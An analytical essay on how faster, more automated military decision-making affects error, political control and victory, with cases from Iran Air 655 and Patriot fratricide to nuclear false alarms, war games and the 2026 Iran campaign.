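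Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed. Its recorded data showed the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian code, while men in the control room reported that it was descending and had sent a military one. He attributed the false reports to stress and to an unconscious tendency to fit the data to the attack they expected. The captain of USS Sides, a less advanced frigate nearby, later wrote that he had judged the same aircraft to be no threat.

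An automatic mode might have done better or worse, depending on the rule. Software set to fire only at aircraft diving towards the ship would not have fired on the airliner, because the system had the correct altitude for it. With a rule to fire at any unidentified aircraft approaching from Bandar Abbas, the same people would probably have died. The choice of rule, and whether someone applied it to the correct data, mattered more than speed.

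### Patriot in 2003

Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003, one battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed its two crew members. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and the rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, so they launched.

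A British board of inquiry found that the software's definition of such a missile was too broad. The aircraft's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery lacked some of the codes needed to recognise it. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, so it could not easily check with anyone else. Its crew had trained to recognise standard threats, but not to spot false alarms.

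On 2 April a Patriot battery killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of an American F/A-18. According to Scharre, the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. The launchers were on standby, so they could not fire, and an officer ordered the crew to make them ready, meaning only to prepare for a decision about whether to fire. But the battery was in automatic mode, so the order was in effect a decision to fire, and the battery fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

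A 2005 review of Patriot's performance by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that crews had learned to trust the largely automatic system, a form of automation bias. Patriot had been designed for heavy missile attacks, but in this war there were few attacks and many friendly aircraft. Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, with eight confirmed successes and one probable one. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 batteries, which gave the software millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. With two million chances and an error rate of one in a million, it would have produced two false targets for every nine real ones.

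### Defence at close range

Similar systems have saved many lives since. On 30 January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to destroy a cruise missile that the Houthis had fired from Yemen and that had come within about a mile of the ship. At the speed of sound, a missile covers a mile in less than five seconds, so the crew had almost certainly decided beforehand to let the Phalanx fire. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, who then led American naval forces in the region, told CBS that captains facing a Houthi ballistic missile had 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to fire.

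In April 2024 Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel, which said that it and its allies had stopped 99% of them. In the June 2025 war, Israel put its success rate against Iranian ballistic missiles at 86%. Both figures are Israel's own. They cover many weapons, including fighter jets, and crews approved many of the shots. The figures show that heavily automated defence can work under a mass attack, but they don't show how much of the success came from letting machines fire without human approval.

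Friendly fire also happens when humans approve the shot. In December 2024 the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 based on the aircraft carrier they were escorting. Both aviators ejected and survived.

### Would the same permission suit an attack?

Militaries already let machines fire in air defence, and advocates of autonomous weapons often cite this as a precedent. But a Phalanx gun protects one ship against objects flying straight at it. Feaver and Geers argue that for nuclear weapons, too, the case for predelegation was much stronger in defence, because there was little time to act and a mistaken shot was less likely to start a wider war.

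Suppose a weapon wrongly attacks one harmless object in every 10,000 it assesses. A ship's gun that assesses 50 objects during a battle would make 0.005 mistakes on average. A group of drones searching a province might assess 20,000 vehicles in a day and make two. The drones make 400 times as many mistakes because their permission covers more objects. Halving that number by limiting the area and hours of the search would prevent as many mistakes as halving the error rate. The drones may also have harder judgements to make, since a lorry carrying shells can look just like one carrying bread.

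| Permission | Condition that must hold | Can a machine check it? | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | A fast object is on course to hit the ship | Yes, by radar, though it may not know whose object it is | The crew switches it off |
| Patriot in 2003 | The object is an enemy missile | Partly, from its speed and path | An operator's veto, if there is time |
| Eisenhower's instructions | A major attack, with no time or means to reach the president | The broken link, yes; what counts as major, only if someone defines it | Contact with the president |
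| Drones hunting supply lorries | The lorry is military, and hitting it is worth the harm nearby | The first part sometimes; the second needs someone to set the values | A time limit or a recall order |

Sensors and clocks can measure speed, course and time, but words such as "major", "grave necessity" and "hostile" leave much of the decision to whoever applies them. A machine can apply a definition of these words consistently, but somebody has to write the definition, and it may fit the next war badly, as Patriot's definition of an anti-radiation missile did.

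How a permission ends also matters. Eisenhower's permission lasted until contact resumed, so ending it depended on the same links whose failure had brought it into effect. A time limit needs no link. An attack drone that must return after 40 minutes will do so even if the enemy jams every radio. Software could also keep to a permission better than people do, because it will not reason, as the major at Kunsan did, that the others might as well go too. A limit on the number of shots would work in the same way, and the 1957 draft's limit on the number of weapons is a precedent.

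But software will also carry on when a sensible person would stop. During the Cuban missile crisis, by Ellsberg's account, two officers on a Soviet submarine believed they were under attack and decided to fire a nuclear torpedo, but a third, whose consent they needed, refused. An army could require a second, independent system to agree before a drone attacks. That would catch some errors, but not those the two systems shared.

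Delegated authority can also spread faster through software. In the Pacific it passed from one officer to the next, and each at least knew that he held it. A programmer who adds a type of lorry to a target list can widen the permission of a thousand drones in one update, perhaps without telling the commander who approved the original list. Eisenhower wanted to approve even the supplementary guidance to his commanders. The equivalent for drones would be to lock the target list, area and time limit together when the commander approves them, and to cancel the permission if anyone changes one of them.

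## Can political leaders keep control when time is short?

Political control is a government's ability to start, limit, redirect and stop the use of force. Leaders can set limits in advance, as Eisenhower did for his commanders. To redirect or stop a fight, they have to learn what is happening, decide, and get an order through before the situation changes, so a faster war threatens those two abilities first. It also threatens their control over whether to start a war when a warning of attack leaves only minutes to respond.

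### The minutes after a warning

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. The table shows roughly how long that decision could take if Russia launched land-based missiles at the United States.

| Minutes after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| Under 1 | Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines |
| A few | Warning crews report how confident they are, and officials may bring in the president |
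| About 10 | Ground radars can confirm the missiles |
| 23 | Last moment to order American land-based missiles out of danger |
| About 30 | Warheads land |

The first three rows come from Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, and the flight time comes from the Congressional Research Service. The 23 minutes is calculated by subtraction. A 1975 RAND report, published by the National Security Archive (2019), estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. The Pentagon's command centre needs about a minute of that to send the order, and the missiles fire about two minutes later, after which nobody can recall them.

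This leaves 13 minutes between the radar's confirmation and the last useful order. The president must use some of that time to reach a secure line, hear the options and prove his identity with a code, and analysts disagree about how much is left for the decision. NTI, an American group that works on nuclear risks, estimates at most 12 minutes, and the Congressional Research Service cites estimates of under 10. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three at best.

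A submarine near the coast could halve the missiles' flight time to 15 minutes. An order would then have to come by minute eight to be useful, so the president might have to act on satellite data alone, unless a radar detected the nearer missiles sooner.

The deadline exists because the United States wants the option of firing its land-based missiles before an attack destroys them. Submarines at sea need about 15 minutes to fire, but they would probably survive the attack and could fire the next day. According to an official critique from the Carter years, a president could decide in a few minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". The Carnegie Endowment (2019) published a proposal called "decide under attack", which would let the president order a delayed response. Defenders of prompt launch reply that the president can already wait, and that having both options strengthens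 deterrence.

Faster software could give leaders more time to decide without making the decision for them. If it cut three minutes from the assessment and briefing, a president with five minutes to think would have eight. By 2025, the head of US Strategic Command had said the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop, according to the Congressional Research Service's primer on nuclear command. The extra time would help only if the software did not also produce more false warnings.

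### Four false alarms

At three in the morning on 9 November 1979, a military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, and told him that some 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski asked for confirmation. The aide called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes this account from the memoirs of Robert Gates, later defence secretary.

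Software for simulating a Soviet attack had fed the live displays at NORAD, the American and Canadian warning command, through a fault that NORAD could never reproduce. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president. NORAD took eight minutes to reach a conclusion, and by then its screens had shown 1,400 missiles, according to a later National Security Archive release. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that the radar sites detected nothing.

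On 3 June 1980 a NORAD computer began putting the digit 2 where its routine messages should have had zeros, a fault the Pentagon later blamed on a 46-cent chip. Screens at bomber headquarters showed two submarine-launched missiles and then 200, and bomber crews started their engines. Commanders stood them down within minutes because the satellites and radars showed nothing unusual. Three days later, while NORAD was trying to isolate the fault, it happened again, and some crews restarted their engines, according to a White House memo written that day.

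The Soviet alarm came on 26 September 1983, when relations were much worse. The United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). Satellite warnings of one American missile, and then four more, reached a bunker commanded by Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov. According to Physics Today, he judged the warnings false mainly because a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles, but he also distrusted the new satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing. It took 23 minutes to confirm that he was right, Business Insider reports. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for rocket engines.

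Soviet forces were organised mainly to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards, so the popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war is doubtful. But on the figures above, an American president would also have had only 23 minutes before losing the chance to launch.

In each case an independent sensor contradicted the alarm. Under a rule requiring satellites and radars to agree, neither a person nor a machine would have fired in any of the four cases, and American warning crews do look for two sources that work on different physical principles. Before the radar evidence was conclusive, Petrov also relied on his view of how the Americans would behave. His inference was sensible, but it would have failed against an enemy who opened with a few missiles aimed at the leadership.

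Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told Carter to expect more false alerts and to rely on the people reading the data. But the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the same faults might have led to worse decisions if they had coincided with a crisis or a Soviet missile test.

### Thirteen days in 1962

President Kennedy had days to decide how to respond to the Soviet missiles in Cuba. On 16 October 1962, the day he saw photographs of the missile sites, he and his advisers talked mostly about what to bomb. By the 20th he preferred a naval blockade. The next day the general who would have commanded the air strike told him that it was not certain to destroy every missile. The blockade gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to turn ships around without a battle. By the 27th a settlement was available that hardly anyone had considered on the first day. Khrushchev would remove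 the missiles, and the United States would promise not to invade Cuba and would quietly withdraw its own missiles from Turkey.

Waiting gave the Soviets time to make most of their medium-range missile sites in Cuba operational. But Kennedy did not know that Soviet troops there already had short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion.

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy had time to set aside a rule for retaliation. On 23 October his advisers had agreed that if a Soviet missile shot down an American reconnaissance plane, aircraft would attack the site that fired it. On 27 October a missile shot one down and killed the pilot. Kennedy waited, and Khrushchev accepted a settlement the next day. Soviet officers in Cuba had fired without Moscow's approval, so a reprisal would have punished Khrushchev for a decision he had not made. Software programmed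 to follow the 23 October rule would have launched the reprisal within seconds.

### When each side reacts to the other's reaction

After the alarms of 1980, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American bombers going on alert and raise their own alert in response, starting a chain reaction. An official would not rule it out. He hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

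Trading programs produced a chain reaction of this kind on 6 May 2010. An investment fund was using a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts. The program set its pace by the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The exchange's software then halted trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

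Suppose the drones of two countries, A and B, meet in a disputed strait. A's software answers each attack with *a* times as much force, and B's with *b* times as much, so each full exchange multiplies the intensity of the fighting by *a* × *b*. If A responds with equal force (*a* = 1) and B with 20% more (*b* = 1.2), the fighting is about 237 times as intense after 30 exchanges. The two governments have two and a half days to notice and intervene if each exchange takes two hours, but only one minute if each takes two seconds.

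Speed does not cause the escalation in this example. If A's software used 0.8 times as much force, the product would be 0.96, and the fighting would die down however fast it went. Restraint by one side can therefore be enough to prevent escalation. Breaking Defense reported in 2024 that expert players in a war game run by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution similarly thought the United States should adopt safety rules for uncrewed aircraft and vessels even if China refused to, or agreed and then cheated.

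The comparison with markets has limits. Drones have to fly to their targets and they run out of ammunition, so 30 exchanges in a minute is plausible for cyber attacks or jamming but much less plausible for bombing. Fighting is also harder to stop, because a market operator can halt every trader at once and nobody can do that to two armies.

### RAND's war game

Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND tested the idea of machine-speed escalation in a war game, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the scenario, China dominated East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it, and all of them had AI and autonomous weapons. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation gives an account of the moves:

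1. The United States launched a cyber attack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI system. It had little effect, because the carrier was not very modern.
2. American and Japanese warships exercised near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their missile defences fully autonomous. China only watched.
3. On its AI's advice, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players could not see the point of this, and the blockade failed.
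4. China then used submarines against shipping and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo vessel. It also shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting the submarines.
5. The United States and Japan sank a Chinese submarine with people on board.
6. China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleet, which suffered casualties and withdrew. The American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

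RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in its wargame. It judged escalation less likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, as on the American and Japanese side, than when machines make the decisions and people are exposed to attack, as on the Chinese side. The American and Japanese arrangement was more cautious, but it left the initiative with China.

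The moves in the game are better evidence about misunderstanding than about speed. The destroyer baffled the American players, and China may have thought that sinking an empty ship was a minor step. The first deaths came after people decided to sink a crewed submarine. "It was a different game after that," Wong said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). RAND called the study exploratory, and the result of this one game depended on who was playing. Running the same crisis several times without autonomous weapons would have shown whether the weapons made the difference.

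Later tests have mostly studied who decides. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared 107 national-security experts with simulated players run by language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute, but the question in its title remains open. Neither study tests what happens when a human leader has two minutes instead of two days. Researchers could test this by giving the same experts a time limit.

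### Can fast defences help leaders wait?

Faster machines could lead to what CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* calls "flash wars", but a reliable automatic defence can also reduce the pressure on a government. Suppose a country has 100 missiles in silos and a surprise attack would destroy 80 of them. Its leader has a strong reason to launch on warning. If interceptors stopped three-quarters of the incoming warheads, the attack might destroy only 20, and the leader could more safely wait to find out whether the warning was real.

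Conventional war provides some support for this. After Israel and its allies stopped nearly all of the drones and missiles that Iran launched in April 2024, President Biden urged restraint, and Israel answered within a week with a small strike. Heavy casualties would have made restraint much harder, although American pressure may have mattered as much as the interceptors.

The same interceptors have a different effect if they protect an attacker's cities. An attacker that destroys 80 of the 100 missiles faces 20 in return. If its defence stops 15 of those, five get through, and a reckless government might think it could bear that. So the effect of a fast defence on the pressure to strike first depends on what it protects, and an opponent may not believe assurances about that. The effect also depends on whether the defence works, which a leader would have to take largely on trust before a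 large nuclear attack.

### Leaders who reach too far down

Fast communications also tempt leaders to take tactical decisions themselves. President Johnson chose bombing targets in North Vietnam over lunch at the White House. During the Cuban missile crisis, Defence Secretary Robert McNamara went to the Navy's command post to ask exactly how a destroyer would stop the first Soviet ship. The admiral in charge resented it and told him the Navy knew how to run a blockade.

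McNamara had good reason to ask, because a shot through a ship's rudder, which the Navy considered routine, might have started a war. Johnson had a similar concern in Vietnam, where he was trying to keep China out of the war. A small action can have large political consequences that the officer at the scene may not know about.

McNamara's question was useful because it concerned the first ship, but a leader cannot give every military action this kind of attention. American forces struck roughly 400 targets on an average day of the Iran campaign, and one person would need 67 hours to review them at ten minutes each. The leader would have to approve most of them with little scrutiny, and reviewing a target such as a bridge would leave less time to consider whether the war should continue.

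### Ways to buy time

Governments can protect their control by building it into weapons beforehand, by keeping the means to intervene, or by agreeing with an opponent to slow down.

| Measure | What it preserves | Does it work at machine speed? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on area, duration and target type | Limiting | Yes, if the weapon enforces them | Leaders may have guessed wrong about the war |
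| A threshold that returns the decision to people | Redirecting and stopping | The pause does; the decision takes as long as people need | The enemy may go on firing |
| Weapons that leaders can recall | Stopping | Only if someone notices in time | Jamming, or a false recall order |
| A hotline | Stopping by agreement | No | Leaders must first know there is a problem |
| An agreement to slow both sides | Potentially all four abilities | Yes, if both build it in | Hard to verify |

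A threshold also has to be something the machine can detect. Software may be unable to detect that someone has died, the event that changed RAND's game. So a government that wants to decide again after the first deaths would need a cruder trigger, such as any attack on a vessel that might have a crew.

Pausing can also help leaders tell whether the other side's attacks are deliberate. In the example of the strait, if A's drones stop attacking and B's attacks were only responses, the fighting ends. If B's attacks continue, they are probably deliberate. A loses whatever B destroys during the pause. A fleet with good automatic defences could keep those running and suspend only its attacks, which is another way a fast defence can give leaders time.

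Leaders can launch bombers during a crisis and still call them back, but they can't recall a ballistic missile. Designers could in principle add a self-destruct command to missiles, but an enemy who learned the code could destroy the whole force in flight. For slower weapons such as drones, a time limit that leaders can extend is safer than a recall order, because if the enemy jams communications, the attack ends when the time runs out.

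Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when important messages had taken hours to arrive. The hotline is useful once leaders know that something has gone wrong. In a one-minute exchange of cyber attacks, they would mainly use it afterwards, to try to convince each other that they had not meant to start a war.

### Which rules bind at machine speed?

Besides calling for appropriate human judgement, the 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing. These limits apply at machine speed if engineers build them into the weapon and test them. Senior officials must also review many autonomous weapons before the services develop or field them. But operator-supervised weapons that defend ships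 and bases against sudden attacks are exempt from that review, and the deputy defence secretary can waive it when there is an urgent military need.

The directive is also a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite. It is unclear whether the update that President Trump ordered for September 2026 keeps these provisions. Just Security adds that there is no agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

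At the Conference on Disarmament in October 2025, a US representative repeated the country's commitment to keep a human in the loop on nuclear weapons, according to the encyclopedia entry *Nuclear command and control*. Congress had already declared, in a statement of policy in the defence act for 2025, that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a presidential order.

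In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is narrower than the American commitment, which also covers the steps that inform the decision. It is not a treaty and provides for no inspections. Either country could honour it and still leave its president three minutes to respond to a software assessment that nobody had time to check.

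Legislatures work much more slowly. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and the War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to report within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities and to withdraw them after 60 days (or 90 in some cases) unless Congress approves. American forces struck more than 1,250 targets in Iran in the first 48 hours of the 2026 war. Congress cannot overrule a nuclear order, and bills to restrict first use of nuclear weapons have not become law. Germany's parliament must approve armed deployments abroad, but the government can act first when the danger is immediate.

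Congress has more influence over a fast war before it begins, when it decides what to fund and on what conditions. For example, a law could require every attack drone to return after 40 minutes unless an officer renewed its orders. That law would apply from the first minute of a war, before any member of Congress knew the war had started.

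## Do faster decision cycles win battles and wars?

When a force makes decisions faster, it usually checks them less and its government loses some control, so it matters what they gain in return. Speed might decide single engagements, such as an exchange of missiles between ships. It might win campaigns, in which many battles settle who holds a country or region. It might also win wars, meaning that a government gets the political result it wanted. The Pentagon's slogan that "speed wins" could mean any of these.

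### What would show that speed wins?

To test whether faster decisions win battles and wars, a researcher would need to measure how fast each side made decisions, without knowing who won. The researcher would also need a clear outcome and a way to rule out other causes, such as better weapons or larger numbers. Data sets of past battles usually record troop numbers, casualties and the winner, but rarely how long each headquarters took to decide.

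Even accurate measurements of how long each side took to decide could mislead, because winning speeds up an army's decisions. If the loser took twice as long, that may be a result of losing. A retreating staff has to pack up its headquarters, has lost touch with half its units and receives contradictory reports, while an advancing staff has working telephones and simple choices.

Famous victories are a poor sample too. Suppose armies attack quickly in 100 battles and slowly in another 100, and win half of each. Speed makes no difference to the results, but someone who studies only the 50 quick victories will find speed in every one. The sample should also include quick defeats, such as Russia's dash for Kyiv in 2022, which ended in retreat within six weeks. *Twenty-First Century Intelligence* warns that drawing lessons from a war risks generalising too much from single events, especially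 when military politics is involved.

In one of the better quantitative tests, the US Air Force in the 1990s compared F-15 fighters that had only voice radio with F-15s that also had Link 16, a data link that shows each pilot what the others can see. According to a 2005 RAND case study, across more than 12,000 training sorties the link raised the number of opponents shot down per F-15 lost from 3.1 to 8.1 by day and from 3.6 to 9.4 at night. Pilots with the link decided sooner because they did not have to describe positions over the radio, but they also knew more, and the trial did not separate the two effects.

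### France, 1940

Germany attacked France and the Low Countries on 10 May 1940. Its tanks crossed the river Meuse at Sedan and reached the English Channel a week later, which cut off the best Allied armies in Belgium. France signed an armistice on 22 June. The Allies had more tanks and guns, so superior numbers cannot explain Germany's victory.

Boyd's followers often cite Germany's 1940 campaign in France, which offers some direct evidence about timing. The historian Robert Doughty describes how the French prepared a counter-attack near Sedan on the evening of 13 May but did not launch it until the next morning. By then German tanks were crossing the Meuse, and they beat back the attack. French doctrine favoured a methodical battle, in which units waited for orders from above. German officers had more freedom, and some exceeded their authority. Heinz Guderian, who commanded the tanks at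 Sedan, argued against orders to halt and found ways around them.

Other historians put more weight on where the Allies had placed their troops. Maurice Gamelin, the French commander, had sent his best mobile forces into Belgium and his main reserve towards the Netherlands, leaving weaker divisions at Sedan. Ernest May blames an intelligence failure and thinks the Allies could have won if they had expected the main attack at Sedan. Karl-Heinz Frieser also points to luck, since German columns sat in enormous traffic jams in the Ardennes, where Allied aircraft could have done terrible damage but hardly attacked.

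These explanations are compatible. A headquarters that takes two days to order a reserve forward may still close a gap if the reserve is one day's march away. If the reserve is a week away, even an instant decision would be too late. The Allied deployment opened the gap, and German speed gave the French too little time to close it. The campaign is good evidence that speed can make an opponent's mistake decisive, but weak evidence that speed would have won without the mistake.

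### The Gulf War, 1991

In 1991 an American-led coalition destroyed an Iraqi army of hundreds of thousands in less than six weeks and lost only 240 of its own troops. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996) rejects the explanation favoured by admirers of manoeuvre, who credit the "left hook", a wide armoured sweep around the Iraqis' western flank. The key battles against the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, were frontal assaults on prepared positions from the direction the Iraqis expected. US Marines also attacked straight through the Iraqi lines, mostly in 1960s tanks, and did not suffer heavy losses either.

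Biddle argued that the result came from new technology combined with a large difference in skill. The Republican Guard hid its tanks behind loose piles of sand, which were visible from thousands of metres away and did not stop shells. Its outposts failed to warn the main force of the attack. These errors would have done less harm against older weapons, but they were disastrous against American tanks with thermal sights that worked through a sandstorm. Biddle later used the term "force employment" for the way an army uses its troops and weapons, including taking cover, spreading out, and supporting infantry and tanks with artillery.

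He tested this with a computer model of the Battle of 73 Easting, in which an American cavalry regiment destroyed a larger Iraqi brigade. Researchers had reconstructed each vehicle's movements, so they could correct an Iraqi error and run the battle again.

| Iraqi positions | Did the Iraqis get warning? | Change on the American side | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | No | None (as it happened) | 2 |
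| Poor | Yes | None | About 2 |
| Well dug in | No | None | 5 |
| Well dug in | Yes | None | Almost 50 |
| Poor | No | Formation strung out | More than 25 |
| Poor | No | No thermal sights | 16 |
| Poor | Yes | No thermal sights | 39 |

Advance warning is the closest thing in the model to a faster Iraqi response. Without it, many Iraqi crews were in air-raid shelters when the shooting began and had to work out whether aircraft or tanks were attacking them. Warning raised American losses about tenfold if the crews were well dug in, but made no difference if they were behind sand piles, unless the Americans lacked thermal sights.

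The simulation gives Boyd's followers more support than Biddle's argument might suggest, because catching the Iraqis unready was enough to defeat them even when they had dug in properly. But surprise was not necessary, since the Americans also won easily against Iraqis who had warning but poor positions. The simulation covers a single desert battle, and surprise is only one way to gain time on an opponent. Still, it can vary the Iraqis' readiness while holding everything else constant, which histories of the war cannot do.

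### The fleet that sank in 2002

In the summer of 2002 the US military ran Millennium Challenge, a partly simulated exercise that cost about $250 million, to test ideas about fast, networked operations. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy side. He avoided radio by using motorcycle couriers and signals agreed in advance. When the American side sent him an ultimatum, he attacked first with missiles and small boats and sank 16 ships. The organisers refloated the fleet and restricted what Van Riper could do next, and he gave up his command in protest. The organisers later acknowledged in their report that they had constrained his side until the ending was scripted.

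Van Riper's messages travelled more slowly than his opponent's, but he had settled the plan beforehand and needed only a short signal to start it. The exercise shows that a force with slow communications can still strike first, but not how often this would work, because the result depended on how the simulation modelled the ships' defences and nobody repeated the attack.

The importance of those defences is clear from a model by the American naval researcher Wayne Hughes, which Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, applies to drones. In a simple version, the number of ships a fleet loses is

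(missiles fired at it − missiles it stops) / hits needed to disable a ship

Suppose a fleet of four ships fights a fleet of six. Each ship fires five missiles, and two hits disable a ship.

| Missiles each ship can stop | If the four ships fire first | If the six ships fire first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The six are all disabled | The four are all disabled |
| 3 | The six lose one ship, then disable all four | The four are all disabled |

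The side that fires first wins when defences are weak, but with better defences the larger fleet wins whether or not it fires first, and firing first saves it only one ship.

An older model gives numbers even more weight. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer writing during the First World War, assumed that both sides fire continuously and that every soldier or gun can hit any target. These assumptions produce the square law of attrition, under which 70 tanks have 49% of the strength of 100 equally good ones. The crews of the 70 tanks would have to be about twice as effective to match the larger force.

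A faster side might instead get a head start. If each tank destroys an enemy tank every ten minutes, the 70 tanks need a little over four minutes of unanswered fire to cut the enemy's 100 to 70. If each destroys one a minute, they need 26 seconds. So even in a model dominated by numbers, a head start of a few seconds matters more as weapons become deadlier. Neither model includes cover, which matters most to Biddle, or confusion, which matters most to Boyd.

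### Iraq, 2003 and after

The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 brought down Saddam Hussein's government in less than three weeks, according to Hosmer's *Why the Iraqi resistance to the coalition invasion was so weak* (2007). Many officers took this as proof that their methods worked. The Marine Corps Association's *Implications from Operation Iraqi Freedom for the Marine Corps* concluded that "maneuver warfare worked". *How We Took Saddam and His Airport by Surprise* (2025), a participant's account published by RealClearHistory, describes troops who had fought for 50 hours with little rest, then pushed on to Baghdad's airport before the Iraqis could organise a defence.

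But moving fast is different from having better information or a faster staff. Just before the drive on the airport, the same force met, at a bridge on the Euphrates, the largest Iraqi counter-attack of the war. Sensors should have revealed the size of the attack well in advance, but MIT Technology Review (2004) reported that the technology fell far short of expectations.

Speed also probably did not break the Iraqi army's will. Some officers had planned to surrender before the bombing began. One battalion of 520 men had lost 90 to desertion by then, and only 150 were left when its commander surrendered. Nor was the army paralysed, since it moved parts of four Republican Guard divisions into the path of the advance, although it coordinated them badly.

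The speed of the American advance may even have strengthened Iraqi resistance in Nasiriyah. The pace tired drivers and left less time for planning, which probably contributed to an American maintenance company getting lost in the city, where Iraqis ambushed it. Some Iraqi soldiers there who had been preparing to desert may have decided to fight after seeing the ambush succeed.

The Ashbrook Center's *Transforming Transformation* credited networks with greatly increasing the speed of command, but concluded that the invasion had vindicated Biddle's emphasis on skill. That seems about right. Speed probably shortened the campaign, but a slower advance would probably also have beaten such a weak army.

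The quick victory did not settle the war, as an insurgency followed and American troops stayed until 2011. The Lexington Institute's *Military Transformation Falters in Mesopotamia* argued that the race to Baghdad had helped cause the insurgency, because American forces bypassed much of the Iraqi army, which dispersed and later supplied fighters. This is plausible, but the occupation authorities also disbanded that army in May 2003, which would have left many armed men without pay even if the Americans had advanced more slowly.

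### Why has faster targeting in Ukraine gone with attrition?

Drones have greatly sped up targeting in Ukraine. Davis reports that howitzer crews have halved the time an unplanned fire mission takes and can return enemy artillery fire in 30 seconds. Yet since late 2022 the front has moved slowly, with heavy losses on both sides.

Part of the reason is that tempo is relative. If both armies halve their targeting time, neither gains on the other. Valery Zaluzhny, then Ukraine's top commander, described the deadlock in 2023: "we see everything the enemy is doing and they see everything we are doing".

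Faster targeting also hurts attackers more than defenders. Defenders can stay in trenches, but attackers have to gather and cross open ground. Suppose a company is exposed for 30 minutes during an attack. If the defender needs 20 minutes to spot it and open fire, the company spends 10 minutes under fire. If the defender needs only five, it spends 25. When both sides speed up, attacks by either side become more likely to fail. Even troops who take a position may not hold it, because drones can find them after they bunch together to take it. Davis therefore expects forces to spread out, gather briefly to attack and then scatter again.

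Other things have changed besides speed. Ukraine can make about four million drones a year, and that many would be deadly even with slower targeting. Minefields and shortages of shells and soldiers have also slowed attacks.

A comparison of two Ukrainian offensives favours Biddle. In September 2022 Ukrainian forces broke through thinly held Russian lines near Kharkiv and recovered thousands of square kilometres in a few weeks. In the summer of 2023 they attacked in the south with more Western equipment, but gained little against Russian forces that had spent months digging trenches and laying mines. The offensives differed most in how well the defenders had prepared, and speed did not overcome those preparations in the south. Boyd's followers can still reasonably say that Kharkiv shows what speed does to a confused enemy.

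### Iran, 2026

The American and Israeli campaign against Iran is the best recent test of whether fast targeting produces political results. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, through 6 April, or about 340 a day, according to CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, put the opening pace at more than double that of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

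Officials gave AI much of the credit. Stanley (2026), testifying to Congress for the Pentagon's AI office, said that Maven and a linked data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said AI had cut the time to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. That could let a crew flying towards a missile battery turn away before being hit.

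Both claims come from organisations that use or supply the tools, and neither shows how many strikes depended on the time saved. Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026) reports that General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, said 4,000 of the targets were "dynamic", meaning that forces engaged them in real time. The other 9,000 or so, more than two-thirds, were presumably planned in advance, so saving a few minutes would rarely have mattered. Software may still have helped planners get through such a long list.

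Admiral Cooper, who led the campaign, said the United States had met its military objectives in under 40 days by weakening Iran's ability to threaten the region. Caine said the strikes had destroyed about 80% of Iran's air defences. Ben-Yishai estimated in June that the war had set back Iran's nuclear programme by three to five years (*What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain*, 2026).

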